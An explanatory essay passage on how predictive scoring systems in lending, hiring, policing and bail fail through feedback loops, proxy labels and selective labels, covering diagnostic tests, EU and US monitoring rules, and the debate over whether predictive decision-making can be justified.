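Retraining is often the right response to a distribution shift, but it can make a data feedback loop worse. If a police force gives recent records more weight to keep up with changes in crime, it speeds up the loop. If it keeps its old records to slow the loop, its forecasts go out of date.

Retraining does nothing for a proxy target, because the new records contain the same label error as the old ones.

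Recalibration can also do harm. If a lender's own interest rates are causing the extra defaults, a single correction to the odds still repairs the calibration, so under the rule from Shoeibi and colleagues the lender would recalibrate. But the lender would then raise its rates again in response to the higher predictions, causing more defaults.

The right response therefore depends on the cause, but several causes produce the same symptoms.

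| Cause | Symptom in the usual metrics | Diagnostic test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy target | None, because the metrics use the same label | Measure the target for a sample and compare people with equal scores | Choose a better label |
| Proxy features | Good overall figures, with errors concentrated in one group | Check calibration and errors by group | Find better features, or use group membership where the law allows |
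| Selective labels | Good results on accepted cases | Accept a random share of would-be rejects | Train and test on their outcomes too |
| Data feedback loop | New records agree with the forecasts | Compare with records that do not depend on the model's decisions | Discount records by patrol presence, or use only reported incidents |
| Self-fulfilling prediction | AUC holds or rises, and calibration returns after retraining | Withhold the score from a random group | Change the action that does the harm, and predict outcomes under each option |
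| Self-defeating prediction | AUC falls and the model overestimates risk | Withhold the score from a random group | Keep a useful warning, and predict risk without the intervention |
| Covariate shift | PSI rises, while accuracy for each type of case stays the same | Reweight old cases to the new mix | Reweight, retrain or collect data on the new types |
| Label shift | AUC is steady, but calibration fails | See whether one correction to the odds fixes it | Recalibrate |
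| Concept shift | PSI may be zero, but calibration fails | Compare outcomes for the same features in both periods | Retrain on recent outcomes |

A steady AUC with poor calibration could result from label shift, a concept shift that affects everyone alike, or a self-fulfilling prediction. More monitoring of the same metrics will not show which one is the cause.

### Measurements that tell the causes apart

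Suppose the default rate rises from 10% to 20% among borrowers who look the same on paper. The cause may be the economy or the interest rates the lender sets using its score. The lender could tell which if it had given a random group its best rate regardless of score. If defaults doubled in that group too, the cause is outside the lender's pricing, but if they stayed at 10%, the score caused the rise by assigning higher rates.

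To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, the lender needs about 200 borrowers in each group. Smaller differences require many more. Duarte and Fonseca found an effect of 3.2 percentage points. For the same chance of detecting an increase of that size in the default rate, from 20% to 23.2%, the lender would need about 2,600 borrowers in each group.

Withholding a good score from a group makes decisions about that group worse. The lender earns too little on the group's riskier members, and a hospital might miss a patient whom the score would have flagged. In hospitals, it makes sense to randomise by clinician rather than by patient, as van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend, because a doctor who sees scores for half of her patients may start guessing them for the rest.

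For rejected applicants, the equivalent experiment is to accept a small share at random, the simplest form of exploration. Suppose a lender gives 100 of them one-year loans of $1,000 at 16% interest and loses $700 on each default. If three-quarters default, roughly the rate at Monedo, the lender loses $52,500 on those loans and earns $4,000 on the others. For a net loss of $48,500, it learns the default rate among the people it rejects to within about 8 percentage points. The 75 people who defaulted also now have a default on their credit records, a harm that doesn't appear in the lender's accounts.

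Neither experiment can expose a bad label, because both measure success by that label. The operator needs an independent measure of the target to do this. Obermeyer and colleagues found a gap of one chronic condition between Black and White patients with the same high score. If the number of conditions has a standard deviation of 2.5 among such patients, a clinic could probably detect that gap by examining 100 people from each group. At $300 per examination, this would cost $60,000. The clinic would also have to consider who agrees to come, since patients who distrust doctors may stay away.

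Audits by group and over time are the cheapest of these measurements because they use existing records. The lender should compare loans of the same age, for example by checking each month's loans six months after making them, so that older loans don't look worse just because they have had more time to default. It also needs to know or estimate each person's group, and errors in those estimates tend to hide disparities.

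Such audits are slow for small groups. If a group receives 5% of a lender's 2,000 loans each quarter, a true default rate of 10% among its 100 loans could easily appear as anything from 4% to 16%. A full year of loans narrows the range to between 7% and 13%, but by then a problem that began in January has lasted all year. Checking more groups also increases the number of false alarms. Even when nothing is wrong, 20 comparisons at the 5% significance level produce one false alarm on average.

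Solozobov recommends periodic audits that use real outcomes, and *champion/challenger* testing, in which a company sends a fraction of its cases to a rival model. Such testing is a sensible way to choose between two models, but a challenger trained on the same accepted borrowers and the same label will probably share the champion's blind spots.

### Monitoring duties in the EU and the US

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems, which include most systems that score people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. If such a system continues to learn after release, its developers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and take appropriate measures against any loops that remain. Other articles require developers to monitor how their high-risk systems perform in use.

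These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems used in areas such as credit and hiring. The clause on feedback loops also may not cover every system that creates one. A model that updates itself after every repayment clearly continues to learn. A bank that installs a newly trained model each January creates the same loop, but could argue that each model is fixed while in use.

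American banking regulators rely on guidance. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk, as the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) announced. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

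The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* recommends that banks compare a model's outputs with real outcomes and watch for changes in products, clients and market conditions that could affect its performance. If the model no longer performs as expected, banks should consider adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding it. The same principles apply to models they buy from vendors.

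The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it is not enforceable. A bank will not face supervisory criticism just for ignoring it, but regulators can still act against legal violations or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk.

The guidance also focuses on harm to the bank. It defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, which describes a lender's losses from underestimating defaults better than the harm to an applicant it wrongly refuses. Comparing the model's outputs with outcomes won't reveal wrongful refusals either, because the bank has outcomes only for the loans it made. The guidance does not call for banks to find out whether the applicants they turned down would have repaid.

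In November 2026 the OCC (2026) issued a separate framework for examiners on what it now calls "Super Intelligence" in banking, including its use in credit decisions. The framework applies mainly to generative AI and agents that act on a bank's behalf. Conventional credit-scoring models remain under the April guidance.

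## Whether these failures count against predictive decisions as such

Anyone who repairs a predictive system with better labels, exploration or randomised trials assumes that a prediction is a reasonable basis for the decision. Wang and colleagues dispute that assumption in *Against Predictive Optimization*.

1. The same failures recur across systems with very different purposes.
2. The failures follow from using predictions about individuals to make decisions, so careful engineering would not have prevented them.
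3. Better modelling does not remove them.
4. Developers should therefore have to justify using predictions at all, and those who can't should not go ahead.

Wang and colleagues called such systems "presumptively illegitimate" in a draft from February 2023. They argue instead in the abstract of the 2024 published version that predictive optimization fails on its own terms. They do not condemn every use. A travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday and sends them adverts needs little justification, because little depends on the result.

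### Eight systems and seven flaws

Wang and colleagues collected 47 examples from sources such as the first 100 New York Times search results for "algorithm", papers from a leading machine-learning conference, and data-science competitions with prizes above $50,000. From these they picked eight widely used systems with serious consequences, all still in operation and documented well enough to criticise. The last column of the table shows how many of the seven flaws they found direct evidence for.

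| System | What it predicts | What the prediction decides | Flaws with direct evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Re-arrest or failure to appear in court | Release before trial, or the amount of bail | 6 |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Foster-care placement or repeated referrals | Whether to investigate a family for child maltreatment | 6 |
| HireVue | Success after joining a firm | Who gets an interview or a job | 3 |
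| EAB Navigate | Varies by college, such as enrolment the next autumn | Which students get extra help | 2 |
| Facebook's suicide prediction | Whether reviewers judged someone to be at high risk | Whether to request a welfare check | 2 |
| Optum ImpactPro | Health-care costs | Places in a programme for high-risk patients | 2 |
| Upstart | Repayment or future salary | Loans and interest rates | 1 |
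| Velogica | Death or a lapsed policy | Life insurance and its price | 0 |

Four of the seven flaws are already familiar: actions that don't help or that change the outcome, proxy targets, training data that differ from the cases the system is used on, and errors that affect some groups more than others.

Another objection is that some outcomes are hard to predict by any method. Wang and colleagues cite research in which COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice, and a formula with two inputs did nearly as well as COMPAS, which uses 137. They also object that people often can't contest a score. In the Netherlands, a fraud-detection system led to false accusations against 30,000 parents, and the government resigned over the scandal. Finally, people adapt to scores in ways that make the scores less informative. In one test of automated video interviews,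 candidates scored higher if they wore glasses or sat in front of a bookshelf.

### How widely the failures recur

Wang and colleagues had direct evidence for 22 of the 56 combinations of system and flaw, and 12 of those 22 concern COMPAS and the Allegheny tool. For the other 34, they relied on research about similar systems or on their own reasoning. They blame the gaps partly on companies' secrecy. This is plausible, since Velogica's maker had published nothing about the system's accuracy.

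The sample can't show how common the flaws are in general, because a newspaper search for "algorithm" is likely to turn up controversies, and the researchers then chose the most consequential cases. A flaw can also be present without doing much damage. HireVue's AUC of 0.68 on some measures of job performance shows a limit on prediction, but an unaided recruiter might do worse.

The failures recur in lending, hiring and policing, but they are not equally serious. Lenders have the best label, because repayment is close to what they care about, though they lack outcomes for the people they refuse. Employers likewise lack outcomes for the people they reject, and their labels are worse, since ratings and length of stay are poor measures of good work. Police forces are in the weakest position, because nobody has a reliable record of who commits crimes, and patrols help to create the records that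 exist.

### Whether prediction is to blame

The second premise is more doubtful. The definition that Wang and colleagues use excludes PredPol, which made forecasts about places, and hiring models that copy recruiters' past choices instead of predicting a future outcome. Yet PredPol's forecasts are susceptible to feedback loops, and the hiring models can learn recruiters' prejudices. So at least some of these failures have little to do with predicting what individuals will do.

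People fail in the same ways. A loan officer who turns down an applicant never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. A recruiter who judges candidates by the name of their university is using a proxy. At one large company, recruiters found far fewer successful candidates per interview than an algorithm was estimated to find.

Unequal error rates are another example. Suppose a perfectly calibrated score gives everyone a risk of reoffending of either 10% or 50%, and a court detains everyone at 50%. In group A, 200 of 1,000 people are at 50%, and in group B, 500 of 1,000 are. The court detains 12% of the people in group A who would not have reoffended (100 of 820) and 36% of those in group B (250 of 700). Wang and colleagues count such gaps against predictive systems, because no calibrated score can avoid them when the groups' underlying rates differ. But a human judge who assessed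 the same risks correctly and used the same cut-off would make the same errors.

Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is noisy, expensive and biased, but point out that it isn't the only alternative to prediction. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, American authorities used broad categories, such as age bands and health workers, rather than ranking everyone by predicted risk of death. People could understand these categories, plan around them and argue about whether they were fair.

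### Bail decisions in New York City

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared a model with human judges. After an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. State law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would miss a court date, so in the paper's main results "crime" means a missed court date.

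Their 2017 working paper describes data on 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. The model used age, current charge and criminal record, but not race, and its AUC was 0.707. Judges released 48.5% of the 1% of defendants the model rated riskiest, and 56.3% of those released missed court.

That alone does not prove that the judges were wrong, because they may have been willing to accept high risks. To find out, the researchers compared strict and lenient judges, whose defendants were alike on average because cases went to whoever was working that day. If strict judges rank people correctly, the additional defendants they jail should be the riskiest of those a lenient judge would release.

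The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth. All of these extra people could have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third did. Jailing these extra people reduced missed court dates by 9.9%, whereas following the model's ranking would have reduced missed dates by 20.1%. The outcomes needed for this comparison are known, because the model picks additional people to jail only from those the most lenient judges had released.

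Replacing the judges' ranking would also mean releasing people they had jailed, and nobody knows what those people would have done. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated this from the outcomes of released defendants with similar records. For every 1,000 defendants, the judges jailed 264, and 113 of those they released missed a court date. Using the model to choose the same number of people to jail would have reduced missed dates by 24.7%, to 85. Alternatively, courts could have used it to jail only 154 people, about 42% fewer, with the same number of missed dates.

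These estimates would be too high if judges had jailed people for good reasons that the records omit, such as a gang tattoo. The researchers tested a worst case by assuming that everyone the most lenient judges would have jailed would have missed court if released. The gains fell to about 14% fewer missed court dates or 19% fewer people in jail. They remained substantial because most of the benefit came from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released and whose outcomes were on record.

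Black and Hispanic defendants made up 90.1% of those the model would have jailed, compared with 88.9% of those the judges jailed. A version that could not jail more people from these minorities than the judges did kept almost all of the gain. Ranking people by the risk of a missed court date would also have cut re-arrests by 11.1%. In data on 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large counties, where the model predicted either a missed date or a re-arrest, the gains were smaller but still large, with 18.8% less crime or 24.5% fewer people in jail.

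Inconsistency seems to be one reason for the judges' mistakes. A second model, trained only to imitate their decisions, ranked defendants better than the judges did. The model lacked what judges saw in the courtroom, so it should have done worse if they had used that information well. More recently, Courthouse News reported Ashesh Rambachan's estimate that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. That figure is a minimum, so we cannot tell from it whether most judges do.

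The bail study is good evidence that judges rank defendants badly, but weaker evidence about what would happen if a court adopted the model. The simulation assumes that judges follow every recommendation. It also compares only two ways of choosing whom to jail, though a court has options besides jail. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which reminding defendants of their court dates reduced missed appearances.

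### Whether better modelling removes the failures

Changing the label in the health care algorithm removed most of the measured bias without a different training method, which is direct evidence against the third premise. Analysts could do this because they can inspect an algorithm's label, change it and rerun the algorithm on the same patients, whereas they cannot rerun a judge's decisions in this way.

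Such improvements are sometimes possible even when outcomes are missing. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* gives a method for checking whether a yes-or-no rule could be improved. It measures accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by the difference in selection rates between the two groups. In some cases an auditor can construct another rule that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. The researchers are still working on the software and on applications to real data.

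In practice, outsiders rarely get the access they need to inspect these systems. HireVue released an audit of its software in 2020, but anyone who downloaded it had to agree not to share or quote it without permission. Upstart's model has more than 1,600 inputs, and applicants do not know how it combines them. Courts can at least require a judge to give reasons, so algorithms have an advantage here only if their owners allow inspection.

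Wang and colleagues agree that causal methods, simpler models and oversight can help, but they add that each of these changes moves a system slightly away from predictive optimization as they define it. This makes the third premise hard to refute, because a successfully repaired system can be counted as no longer an example of predictive optimization.

The premise is more convincing as a criticism of products that vendors sell as ready to use anywhere. The Public Safety Assessment, a risk score that many American courts use, drew on 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions. In some places that adopted it, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so the score's thresholds led courts to detain too many people. Fixing this requires local data and some years of outcomes, which makes the product less cost-effective.

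How much modelling can fix these failures also depends on the field. A lender can test interest rates at random and lend to some people it would normally refuse. An employer can do something similar with interviews, provided it first finds a decent way to measure good work. A police force can weaken a feedback loop by using only crimes that residents report, but no modelling technique can identify who committed the crimes that nobody reported.

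### Judging the decision instead of the prediction

Liu and colleagues, in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, propose evaluating a predictive system as a change of policy. The test is whether people's outcomes are better than they would have been under the alternative, such as unaided judgement or a simple rule. For one person, the benefit of an action meant to prevent a bad outcome is

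benefit = risk without the action − risk with the action.

A risk score estimates, at best, how likely an outcome is without intervention, not how much an intervention would change that likelihood. Suppose a college can offer advice to 100 students. One group of 100 has a 60% risk of dropping out, which advice would reduce to 58%, perhaps because most of them plan to move away. Another group of 100 has a 30% risk, which advice would reduce to 15%. If the college uses a perfectly accurate risk model to pick the students at highest risk, it will advise the first group and prevent two dropouts. It would have prevented 15 by advising the second group.

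Sometimes the decision-maker already knows how a decision will affect the predicted outcome. A defendant in jail can't skip a court date, which is one reason Kleinberg and colleagues chose to study bail. A rejected applicant can't default on a loan that the bank never made. Predictions are most useful in decisions like these, although the decision-maker must still consider how jail affects a defendant's job and family, or how refusal affects an applicant. If a bank uses the score to set the interest rate, it has to find out how much the rate changes the risk of default. A police force likewise has to find out how much crime an extra patrol prevents.

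Wisconsin's schools use a Dropout Early Warning System to identify students who are unlikely to graduate. The system ranked students accurately by risk, but a 2023 study by Juan Carlos Perdomo and others suggested that it had little or no effect on how they fared, according to Liu and colleagues. The study was observational, not a randomised trial, so a small benefit remains possible. One plausible explanation is that teachers often already know who is struggling, and a warning doesn't itself provide extra help such as tutoring.

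At Georgia State University, by contrast, a six-year randomised trial of an advising programme that used student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. The trial shows that data-driven help can work, but not how much of the gain came from the data and how much from the advisers.

A randomised trial can also test whether a score improves a judge's decisions. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge saw a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment in a random half of the hearings. The researchers counted it as a mistake to demand cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it, or not to demand it from someone who then missed court or committed a crime.

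Nobody observes what people on cash bail would have done without it, but randomisation still lets us compare the number of mistakes. Suppose a judge decides 1,000 cases without the score and 1,000 with it. Without the score, the judge releases 700 people without cash bail, and 100 of them misbehave. With the score, the judge releases 720, and 105 misbehave. If N people in each group would have behaved well without cash bail, the judge wrongly demands it from N − 600 people in the first group and N − 615 in the second. Adding the people who misbehaved after release gives N − 500 mistakes without the score and N − 510 with it, so the score prevents 10 mistakes whatever N is.

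In the real trial, showing the judge the score did not detectably reduce mistakes. The judge agreed with the recommendation in 76% of cases when shown it and 70% when not, but was wrong about as often either way. Following the recommendations automatically would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, largely because it would have required cash bail from more people who would have behaved well. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that a large language model would have done worse than the judge.

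This does not contradict the New York study, because the Public Safety Assessment is a simple points formula, while Kleinberg and colleagues trained their model on hundreds of thousands of local cases. *Man and machine* concludes that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far, but it found only one advanced machine-learning system in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. The trials therefore provide little evidence about what a better model could do. How judges would use such a model is also hard to learn from the simulations.

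### Who should have to justify the system

Wang and colleagues list 27 questions that a developer should answer before deployment. Coston and colleagues similarly propose that an organisation ask whether a predictive task is legitimate before building anything. At present, it is mostly campaigners, journalists and academics who have to show that a system is harmful.

The case for shifting the burden is good even if the second and third premises are only partly true, because developers and their customers have the evidence or can collect it. They know what the label is, and they can withhold scores at random or measure the target for a sample of people. Outsiders usually get this evidence only through a leak, a lawsuit or an unusually cooperative company.

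Developers should have to show that a system gives better results than a realistic alternative, which could be a simple rule or a lottery as well as a person. They should not have to prove that it has none of the seven flaws, since no human process could pass that test either. If the estimates for New York are right, a city that keeps its old method is jailing many people who would have come back to court. Wang and colleagues say that a flawed system may be legitimate if the available alternatives, including having no system, would cause other serious harms.

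How much proof to demand depends on the stakes. Wang and colleagues expect more proof from governments than from companies, more where people have no alternative, and more for decisions that impose burdens than for those that offer opportunities. On that basis, lenders and employers have some latitude, because applicants can usually try elsewhere. They have less if the whole market uses the same score, because one mistake can then get a person rejected everywhere.

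Predictive policing calls for the most proof, because nobody can choose a different police force and a mistaken stop or arrest is a burden. The evidence is also thinnest there, because few departments have kept, or at least shared, records of where their patrols went. Without such records, a department can't show what its officers did with the forecasts, let alone whether anyone was safer as a result.
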